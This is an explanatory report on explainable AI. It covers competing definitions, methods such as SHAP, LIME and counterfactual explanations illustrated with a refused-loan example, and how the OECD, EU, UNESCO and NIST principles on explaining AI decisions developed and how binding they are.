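# Major international studies on explaining AI decisions and what they found

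## What it means to explain an AI decision, and the main ways of doing it

Explainable AI is the field of research and policy that deals with whether people can understand the decisions of AI systems and what should happen when they cannot. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and courts in the United States to estimate whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Since 2018, international organisations, expert panels, standards bodies and financial supervisors have published many studies on the subject.

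In the usual example, a bank refuses a loan because its model scored the application below the bank's cut-off. When the applicant asks for an explanation, the request can mean at least four different things.

### Four questions about a refused loan

Most loan applicants want to know which facts in their file lowered the model's score. The bank staff who check its models need to know how the model works for every application it might receive. A consumer group may care mainly about what the bank discloses, starting with whether it uses AI for lending at all. If the debt figure in an applicant's file belongs to someone else, a court will ask who is responsible for the decision.

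Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. A bank could publish every number inside its model without helping an applicant understand the decision. It could also give the applicant a good reason, such as debts that were too high, while keeping the model secret.

Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human (the "why"), and interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings (the "how"). These definitions follow *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors.

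Transparency means disclosing information about a system's use, data, design and limits, whether or not anyone can explain a single decision. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts disclosing that AI is in use first. The principle does not generally extend to source code, which may be a trade secret and which most applicants would learn nothing from.

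Accountability means responsibility for the decision. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats transparency as a precondition of accountability. A court, for example, would struggle to assign blame for a system it knows nothing about. One common way to keep someone accountable is human oversight, which lets a person check, override or stop an AI system. Oversight also depends on explanation, because a loan officer who sees only a score of 0.35 has little basis for overruling it.

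Explicability, a broad term from ethics, is the principle that AI processes should be open and that people affected by a decision should, as far as possible, get an explanation of it. *A Unified Framework*, a survey of AI ethics codes by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, uses the term to cover both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

How much explanation an AI decision needs depends on the stakes. NIST advises developers to consider doing more about transparency and accountability in high-stakes uses, where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood, rights or life.

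### The same words in opposite senses

Official documents can differ in how they use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability". NIST uses explainability to mean *how* a system made a decision, and interpretability to mean *why* it did so and what the output means to the user. The Financial Stability Institute uses the terms the other way round, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

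*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and reported that AI standards writers had no consensus on the meaning of "explainability" or "interpretability".

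| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Why the model produced this output | How the model arrived at it |
| NIST | How the system made the decision | Why it made the decision, and what that means to the user |
| ISO/IEC | Whether a given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Comes under explainability |
| OECD | Whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about | No separate definition |
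| Nannini and colleagues | The ability to communicate useful information about the inner functioning | The human ability to understand the functioning directly |

Because of this clash, two compliance officers could describe the same system in opposite terms and both be right. If the bank runs a complex model and attaches a short list of reasons to each refusal, the model is explainable but not interpretable in the Financial Stability Institute's terms. In NIST's terms, the reasons make it interpretable, but it still isn't explainable. An earlier draft taxonomy by NIST (2021) helps explain the agency's usage. In that draft, explainability concerns whether people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability concerns whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

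From here on, this report uses these terms as the Financial Stability Institute defines them. Both properties are matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often have to accept the answer "to a certain extent".

### Why people can read a short decision tree and not a deep network

A decision tree is a series of questions with a decision at the end of each branch. A simplified tree for a lender might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, refuse anyone else who missed a payment in the past year, and lend to the rest. Applicants can follow their branch to see the reason for their result. The tree also shows what the model would decide for everyone else. Such a model is inherently interpretable, meaning it is simple enough to read directly and needs no separate explanation.

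Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints the full rules of a real model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts, uses more than 130 factors. The two have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

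Those rules look like a rule of thumb that somebody jotted down, but a program found them. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With the penalty λ set at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The penalty matters because only short trees are readable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can understand up to about seven rules or nodes. No applicant could take in a tree with 200 conditions.

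A deep neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, puts the total through a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Each step is simple enough to do on paper, but the network is hard to understand because there are so many steps and they depend on each other. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. It had only a few dozen units but 941 weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. No single weight stands for debt or income, and each weight's effect on the score depends on the values passing through the others, so a reader with the complete list of weights would still have no rule to quote to the applicant.

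Large language models are the best-known form of general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks). They select each piece of text at random from the more likely candidates, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

People call models of this sort black boxes. A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is secret, but judging by its documentation, Rudin thinks outsiders could understand it if the company published it. A deep network with a billion weights remains too complex to follow even when its weights are public. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification has separate names for the two cases, "closed box" for a lack of access and "opaque box" for a lack of intelligibility.

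The OECD warns that requiring explainability may reduce accuracy, since designers may have to cut the variables down to a set small enough for humans to understand. Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist. Rudin sees little difference in performance between simple and complex methods when the data come as meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from people who could read the results and correct the data. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages on images. Loan files consist mostly of meaningful columns, so the case for a readable model is especially strong in lending.

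### SHAP

A bank that uses a black box has to rely on post hoc explanation, in which a separate technique accounts for the output after the model has produced it. A local explanation covers one decision, which is what the applicant needs. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour and is more useful to supervisors and the people who check models.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a local method that divides a score among the inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. In SHAP, the players are the features, such as income and debt, and the payoff is the difference between an applicant's score and the score expected when nothing is known about the applicant.

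In an invented example, an applicant has two features, income and debt. The expected approval score is 0.50 with no information, 0.60 with income alone, and 0.30 with debt alone. With both, it is 0.35, the actual score. How much of the fall from 0.50 to 0.35 comes from debt depends on which feature one reveals first.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 to 0.60: +0.10 | 0.60 to 0.35: −0.25 |
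| Debt first | 0.30 to 0.35: +0.05 | 0.50 to 0.30: −0.20 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.225 |

SHAP takes the average. Income contributes +0.075 and debt −0.225, and together they make −0.15, which is exactly the difference between 0.50 and 0.35. For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected score when one knows only the features in *S*. The bracket holds what feature *i* adds to that group. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features both fractions are one half, which gives the averages above.

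Some methods explain a model's score by giving each feature a number and adding the numbers up. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only such method with all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never goes down when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before.

The theorem takes *v* as given, but calculating *v* involves difficult choices. Most models cannot run with the debt field empty, so the software fills in other people's debts and averages the scores. The 0.60 in the example is such an average, not the score this applicant would get with no debt, so paying everything off would not necessarily raise the score by another 0.225. A common shortcut also treats the features as independent, which can pair the applicant's income with debts that hardly anyone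 at that income has. The number of expected scores needed doubles with every added feature, from four for two features to more than a million for twenty. Practical versions of SHAP therefore estimate the values from samples or use the structure of a particular type of model.

The way an explanation is presented can also leave out information. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce a sample sentence for insurance customers from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which driving history has a "40% impact" on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. In that format, the loan applicant would learn that debt had a 75% impact and income 25%, but not that the income had helped.

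### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works by imitation. It builds a small readable model, a surrogate, that behaves like the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for the refused loan would run roughly as follows:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the application, each with some of its facts changed or blanked out.
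2. Run the black box on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, larger the closer it is to the real application.
4. Fit a simple linear formula with only a handful of features to those scores, so that errors on close copies count most.
5. Read the coefficients of the formula as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises $L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$. Here *f* is the black box, *L* is the surrogate's error, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the application *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. (Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the weights as attaching to risk factors whose altered values give similar outputs. In the original method they attach to the altered copies, and depend on how similar the inputs are.)

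Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME can reveal a flaw that an accuracy score misses. Their classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME identified words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic, as important to its predictions. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection.

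The surrogate is a straight-line formula, so it fits well only where the black box is roughly straight near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also note that the choice of building blocks limits what LIME can express. For photographs it works by greying out patches, and no set of patches can convey that a model labels a picture "retro" because the whole picture has a sepia tint. Wachter and colleagues see a three-way trade-off between how well the surrogate fits, how easy it is to understand, and how wide an area it covers. Someone has to choose how wide that area should be, and the applicant will not know who chose it or why.

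SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP and the linear version of LIME both produce additive explanations, and that LIME's fitting step returns the Shapley values if it uses one particular weighting and no complexity penalty. With LIME's original settings, it does not return the Shapley values, and the contributions may not add up to the score.

### Counterfactual explanations

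A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the decision, without describing how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues proposed it for the people affected by such decisions. In their example, a lender rejected an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the applicant with an income of £45,000.

Suppose the applicant with the score of 0.35 earns £40,000 and owes £15,000, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. A counterfactual might read: "If you had owed £9,000 and everything else had been the same, the bank would have offered you the loan." Another might be that an income of £58,000 with the same debts would also have brought the score to 0.50.

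The search for such a statement is ordinary machine learning run in a different direction. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. A counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the application:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term pulls the new score *f(x′)* towards the target *y′*, here 0.50, and *d* measures how far the altered application *x′* lies from the real one. The software raises λ in steps until the score is close enough to the target.

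The choice of *d* can therefore change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Measured in pounds, £6,000 less debt is a smaller change than £18,000 more income, so the applicant is told about debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature typically varies from person to person (its median absolute deviation). If that figure is £3,000 for debts and £12,000 for incomes, the change in debt counts as 2 and the change in income as 1.5, so the applicant is told about income instead.

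Their trials on the law-school network gave odder results. With a plain distance measure, some counterfactuals gave students a fractional value for race, and one included a grade average of 8.4 on a scale that normally stops at 4. Once the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect.

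Advice to earn more is consistent with a SHAP result showing that income helped the applicant, because SHAP compares the applicant with an average one, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with the nearest successful one. An income can be above average and still too low to support the debt.

Rudin doubts that any of this is enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the "minimal" change may differ from person to person and relevant circumstances are often missing from the database. Wachter and colleagues would answer the first point by giving people several counterfactuals, chosen according to what each person can change. That helps with the debt, but not when an applicant's file leaves out the circumstance that matters.

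### Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation can be clear and plausible and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually did. Rudin argues that no separate explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and the bank wouldn't need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

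Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain its decisions either. In US crime data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could reproduce a risk model's predictions quite well with a rule about race, even if the risk model never used it. A defendant who read that explanation would wrongly believe that the model used race.

The inventors of these methods accept much of this. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so they aim only to match the model's behavior near the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee begin from the premise that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Whether a partial match is good enough for a judge or a lender remains in dispute. Counterfactuals avoid some of this difficulty, because anyone with access to the model can run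 the altered application and see whether the decision changes. A counterfactual that passes this check is true of the model, but it is only one fact about how the model behaves.

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text, before they answer. The model generates this text too, so the text may not match the computation behind the answer, even though it reads like an explanation of the answer. Only experiments can show how closely the two match.

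### The kinds of study, and whom they bind

Nannini and colleagues sort policy documents into communications, reports, regulations and standards, and call only the regulations "legally binding". Most of the international studies on explaining AI decisions are not regulations, and their authority varies a good deal.

An intergovernmental recommendation is a text that states have agreed on. The main one is the OECD Recommendation on AI, which contains five principles for AI and five recommendations for national policy. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, notes that adhering states are expected to comply, but that the Recommendation does not specify how compliance should be supervised. Whether a bank has to do anything depends on how its government implements the Recommendation.

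Governments commission expert panels, and scientists write the reports. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with over 100 experts, under a mandate from the nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts kept full discretion over the text. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Other panels do make recommendations, but governments don't have to follow them.

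A technical review surveys explanation methods, and its value depends on its evidence. It is not binding, even when government scientists write it. Eversheds Sutherland's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance* also describes NIST's risk framework, a national document with international readers, as voluntary. NIST is now revising the framework.

Supervisory papers are harder to classify. *Managing explanations* carries a notice that its views are solely those of its authors, so it does not formally bind banks. But its readers include the officials who examine banks and enforce the rules on model risk management, which govern how financial firms document, validate and monitor their models. A bank that makes lending decisions with a model it cannot readily explain therefore has good reason to read it.

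A standard sets out agreed terms and methods in enough detail for engineers to follow. The ISO/IEC specification on explainability, published in September 2025, is partly intended to help firms comply with regulation. Like the organisations' other standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

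## How explicability became an ethical principle, 2018 to 2021

By 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitled people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. That year, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) named the broader idea of explaining AI decisions "explicability" and presented it as an ethical principle. The paper reported the findings of a committee of 12 experts that had begun work in February. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired the committee, and its recommendations were mainly for European policymakers.

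### A fifth principle beside the four of bioethics

The committee compared six existing codes of AI ethics instead of writing another, because it decided there were already enough. They included the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a treatise from IEEE, the engineers' association. The others came from an EU ethics group, a committee of the UK House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups. The six documents contained 47 principles in total.

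Most of the 47 principles fitted under four already used in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people make their own decisions) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). The committee found one other demand, which was to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone responsible for them. It called this explicability and named the two halves intelligibility and accountability.

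Floridi and colleagues argue that AI needs a principle medicine had managed without because a small fraction of humanity designs these systems while nearly everyone lives with the results, and because often only experts, if anyone, can follow how the systems work. They also argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. A bank cannot tell whether its lending model does good or harm without understanding how the model affects customers. It also has to know how the model would make lending decisions before it can sensibly choose whether to hand them over. If the refusals turn out to be unfair, holding the bank to account requires some understanding of why they happened.

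On this argument, explicability is mainly a means to other ends, so how much explanation people need depends on the harm, choice or injustice at issue. That makes it hard to set a fixed requirement.

The six codes also agreed less closely than the single word "explicability" suggests. The Asilomar principles used "transparency", the EU ethics group "accountability", IEEE both, the House of Lords committee "intelligibility", and the Partnership on AI "understandable and interpretable". The article gives no term for the Montreal Declaration. In practice, there can be accountability without intelligibility. For example, a bank could accept full responsibility for a model that nobody understands and compensate everyone it wrongly refuses.

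Two of the committee's 20 recommendations deal directly with explanations. The first is that people should be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions, especially when something has gone wrong. The committee expected this to require separate frameworks for different industries, which professional associations would help write. The second is that courts should have procedures for examining algorithms. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for instance to national security, the committee suggested zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about a system without revealing anything else about it.

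### What the EU expert group asked of a black box

The European Commission set up its own High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group, and Floridi was a member. The group published a draft in December 2018, consulted the public and member states, and delivered a revised text in March 2019 (European Commission, 2019, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*). The revised text came out in April as *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

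The final guidelines have four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped beneficence, which had been in the draft. Under explicability, it wrote that AI processes need to be transparent, that developers and users should communicate a system's capabilities and purpose openly, and that decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect, directly or indirectly. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

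The group accepted that nobody can always explain why a model produced a particular output. For such black boxes it named three other measures that may be necessary:

- traceability, which means keeping records of the data, the methods and the decisions;
- auditability, which means letting assessors examine the system;
- honest communication about what the system can and cannot do.

These are acceptable substitutes only if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

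As substitutes for an explanation, a refused loan applicant would get a record of the data used in the decision, an auditor's report, and perhaps the model's error rate. If the file listed someone else's debt, the record could expose the mistake. An applicant whose file was correct would still not know why the bank had refused the loan.

The group also said that the degree of explicability needed depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It contrasted shopping recommendations, where a mistake raises little ethical concern, with systems that assess whether to release a convicted person on parole. But it did not say that a parole board must avoid black boxes. Rudin, who wants readable models for such decisions, would find this too permissive.

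The guidelines came with a trial list of questions for developers, including whether they had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the application. That question was closer to Rudin's position. After a trial period, the group published a final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020. Its explainability questions were whether the organisation had explained the system's decisions to users and whether it kept surveying users to see if they understood. An organisation can answer yes to both without having considered a simpler model.

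Nannini and colleagues describe the guidelines as the Commission's first systematic attempt to define AI explainability. They note that the group wanted explanations to suit the recipient, who might be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The group also wanted organisations to explain their design choices and their reasons for using AI. SHAP and LIME, which explain a model's outputs, cannot supply an organisation's reasons.

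### The OECD's wording, before and after 2024

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed on 22 May and, unlike the EU guidelines, was agreed by states. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times to prepare it, and a committee of government delegates then turned their work into a draft.

The OECD used the word "explainability" rather than "explicability". Its Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", calls on the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI to provide "meaningful information" that is appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. In the 2019 version, this information should enable everyone affected by a system to understand the outcome. It should also enable those adversely affected to challenge the outcome, using plain information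 about the factors and logic behind it. The state-of-the-art condition matters for black boxes because it limits the duty to what current methods can deliver.

Less than three weeks later, the trade and digital economy ministers of the G20 (2019) met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached the principles to their statement as an annex. This brought in China and India, which are not members of the OECD. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations on national policy. The ministers described the whole annex as non-binding.

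In May 2024 the OECD revised Principle 1.3, and the change is bigger than it looks. Plain information about how a decision came about is now for everyone affected, and it can cover the sources of the data and the processes as well as the factors and logic. But organisations need to provide it only "where feasible and useful". People whom a decision harms should still get information that enables them to challenge it, but the principle no longer specifies what that information must contain. (Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, describe the plain information as having moved from understanding to challenging. The two texts show the opposite.)

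Under the 2019 wording, the refused applicant could claim an explanation of the factors and logic behind the decision as a basis for challenging it. The bank could now reply that explaining the logic isn't feasible. The applicant would then have to argue that no real challenge is possible without it, which seems reasonable but was unnecessary under the 2019 version. The revised principle also doesn't say who decides what is feasible and useful, and in practice the bank will usually decide first.

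### UNESCO's broader demand

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that states could apply it on a "voluntary" basis. Its provisions on explanations are the most demanding of the intergovernmental texts. Under the Recommendation, people should know when AI has informed a decision and be able to ask for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should have access to the reasons for it and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct it, a step that Principle 1.3 does not include.

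UNESCO's members wanted a meaningful explanation to accompany any decision that affects the user, unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. A refused mortgage would probably require one. They also said that transparency may require sharing code or datasets when there is a serious threat to human rights, which the OECD generally does not expect.

The definition of explainability in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence also covers how each "algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the outcome. The Financial Stability Institute calls this interpretability, and it is much harder to provide than a list of reasons. A building block in a decision tree is a question anyone can read, but in a deep network it might be one of millions of weights. The Recommendation softens the demand by saying that outcomes and the steps leading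 to them "should aim to be" understandable and traceable. Unlike the EU group's guidelines, its section on explainability doesn't list other measures to use when a black box can't be explained. But it warns that a lack of transparency can infringe the right to a fair trial, which limits where these systems can legally be used.

| Text | Who should get an explanation | What it should cover | Limits |
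|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | People affected directly or indirectly | The decision, and the system's capabilities and purpose | "To the extent possible"; other measures may stand in for a black box |
| OECD and G20, 2019 | Everyone affected; people adversely affected can also challenge the outcome | The outcome; for a challenge, the factors and logic | Context and the state of the art |
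| OECD, 2024 | Everyone affected; people adversely affected can also challenge the output | Data sources, factors, processes and/or logic; for a challenge, whatever makes it possible | As in 2019, and the details only "where feasible and useful" |
| UNESCO, 2021 | People subject to AI-informed decisions, on request; users facing lasting or risky effects, with the decision | The reasons for the decision; the working of each building block | Context and impact; balance with privacy, safety and security |

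### How many guidelines agreed

While these texts were being written, several research teams counted how often such principles appeared. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents from companies, research institutions and public bodies. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents (87%), followed by justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but no principle appeared in all 84.

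In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 36 prominent documents. They found the theme "transparency and explainability" in 94% of them. A principle of explainability appeared in 78% and one of transparency in 72%. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu had earlier found explicit mentions of transparency in 47 of 50 statements, a count cited in the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*.

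Three surveys with figures around 90% are weaker evidence of consensus than they appear. Their samples overlap, because well-known codes such as Asilomar's appear in survey after survey. Most of the documents that Jobin and colleagues found came from North America and Europe, and hardly any came from Africa or South America. The teams also had to decide which words counted as the same principle. Jobin and colleagues put explainability, explicability, interpretability, disclosure and several other terms under "transparency", so a company that promised only to disclose its use of AI counted the same as one that promised reasons for every decision. Their 87% is a good measure of how many documents promised some kind of openness, but not of how many supported explaining individual decisions.

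### Whether the agreement was only on a word

Despite the convergence, Jobin and colleagues found substantive disagreement over what the principles mean, why they matter, which actors and areas they apply to, and how to put them into practice. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) argues that "transparency" has taken on too many meanings to express a precise policy aim, so policymakers make vague demands and engineers build tools that may not address the concern behind them.

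Nannini and colleagues found the same vagueness in EU, US and UK policy, which they say rests on "coarse notions" of explanation. They warn that this vagueness invites ethics-washing, in which an organisation claims to follow a principle without changing what it does. For example, one bank might announce that it uses AI, another might publish its model's error rate, and a third might give refused applicants the reasons for the decision. All three could say they follow the principle of transparency.

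Giardini and Fischer (2024), in *AI Transparency and Explainability*, compared how governments put Principle 1.3 into practice and found a "patchwork" of three kinds of measures: watermarks on AI output, duties to disclose information, and rights to request it. These measures serve different purposes. A watermark shows that an AI system produced a picture, for example, but does not explain why a bank refused someone a loan. Two governments could therefore both implement the principle and have no requirement in common. Some of this variety is deliberate. Giardini and Fritz explain that the OECD principles are non-binding so that governments can tailor them.

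Defenders of explicability answer that a general principle should be flexible, and that each sector can work out its own version. The AI4People committee had already recommended separate frameworks for each industry. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, an article about medicine, accepts that explicability is an "umbrella term" but still defends it as a principle. It cites a division into four levels: disclosure, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. A hospital or bank could at least use such levels to specify which one it was promising.

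Some sectors began adapting the principle to their own work. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Chemical Research and Development* says that researchers who help develop an AI system need a thorough understanding of its data and structure, while a basic understanding may be enough for colleagues elsewhere in the company. Outsiders often learn less about the system because of trade secrets. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* places explicability alongside the four principles of medical ethics and proposes auditing a model's outputs where full explanation is impossible. It also notes that doctors can treat ordinary prognostic scores as black boxes too, though a colleague can ask a doctor to justify a conclusion. The World Health Organization published its own principles for AI in health in 2021.

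Medicine provides the best precedent for this reply. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) uses informed consent to show how a broad ethical commitment acquires specific content. Respect for a patient's autonomy is as vague as explicability, but courts, ethics committees and professional bodies spent decades developing the fairly definite rules hospitals now have about what a doctor must tell a patient before an operation. The flexibility of explicability is therefore an advantage only where some institution does equivalent work. The chemistry example also shows a risk in leaving that work to each sector, since the people inside the company get the fullest explanation and those outside it get the least.

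### The status of the texts in 2026

*AI4People* is a journal article with no legal force. Its main influence was on the EU guidelines, which remain voluntary. The expert group that wrote them finished its work in 2020, and a recital in the EU's AI Act refers to them as non-binding principles.

The current version of the OECD Recommendation dates from 2024 and is a political commitment without legal force. OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU, and the next review of their implementation is due by 2029. The G20 annex still has the 2019 wording, so a country that belongs to both groups has endorsed two different versions of Principle 1.3. In a later statement, reproduced in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, G20 ministers promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities".

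The UNESCO Recommendation is also still in force, and its implementation is voluntary, according to the OECD policy database entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Inter Press Service pointed out in 2021 that some of the states that agreed to it were known to use AI for mass surveillance, which the text rejects. Those states may not follow the passages on explanation either, despite having agreed to them.

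UNESCO has done more than the other bodies to follow up its text country by country. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, to assess how ready they are to apply the Recommendation. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India published its assessment at a summit in New Delhi in 2026. These assessments examine a country's laws, institutions and infrastructure. The national rules that follow will determine whether a person refused a loan in one of those countries can get the reasons.

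## Technical reviews of what can be explained, 2019 to 2023

The EU expert group wanted organisations to explain AI decisions "to the extent possible", and the OECD limited its principle to what the state of the art allowed. Neither specified how much current methods could explain. Between 2019 and 2023, public bodies, a national academy and a standards organisation published six reviews relevant to this question.

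Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and colleagues wrote the first, *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), for the European Parliament's science and technology panel. It is more useful on institutions than on methods. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published the briefing *Explainable AI* in 2019. A steering group of five researchers, one of them also Uber's chief scientist, developed it.

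In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, advised officials who were preparing to regulate AI, but did not speak for the Commission. In the United States, a 2019 executive order required NIST to plan for technical standards that would support public trust in AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020). NIST published a draft on explanation in August 2020, took comments, held a workshop, and then published the final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021).

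Two shorter documents followed in 2023. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* comes from an industry group within ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, and carries a notice that it may not represent the views of the whole membership. *TechDispatch*, by Vítor Bernardo and colleagues, is a technology briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

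### How much of a deep network anyone could explain

Hamon and colleagues divide transparency into implementation, specifications and interpretability. For example, a bank is transparent about implementation if outsiders know the operations and weights that turn an application into a score. It is transparent about specifications if they also know the model's purpose, training data and training procedure, so that someone else could rebuild it. Interpretability requires people to understand why the model produces its outputs. Hamon and colleagues wrote that AI systems at the time were generally not interpretable in this sense.

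Hamon and colleagues point out that most post hoc methods are statistical tools with errors of their own, so people should not take their output as a true statement about the model. Like Rudin, the Royal Society warns that an explanation can be plausible but wrong. It cites a study which found that the reasons social media users were given for seeing particular adverts were consistently misleading and left out details that would have helped them influence which adverts they saw.

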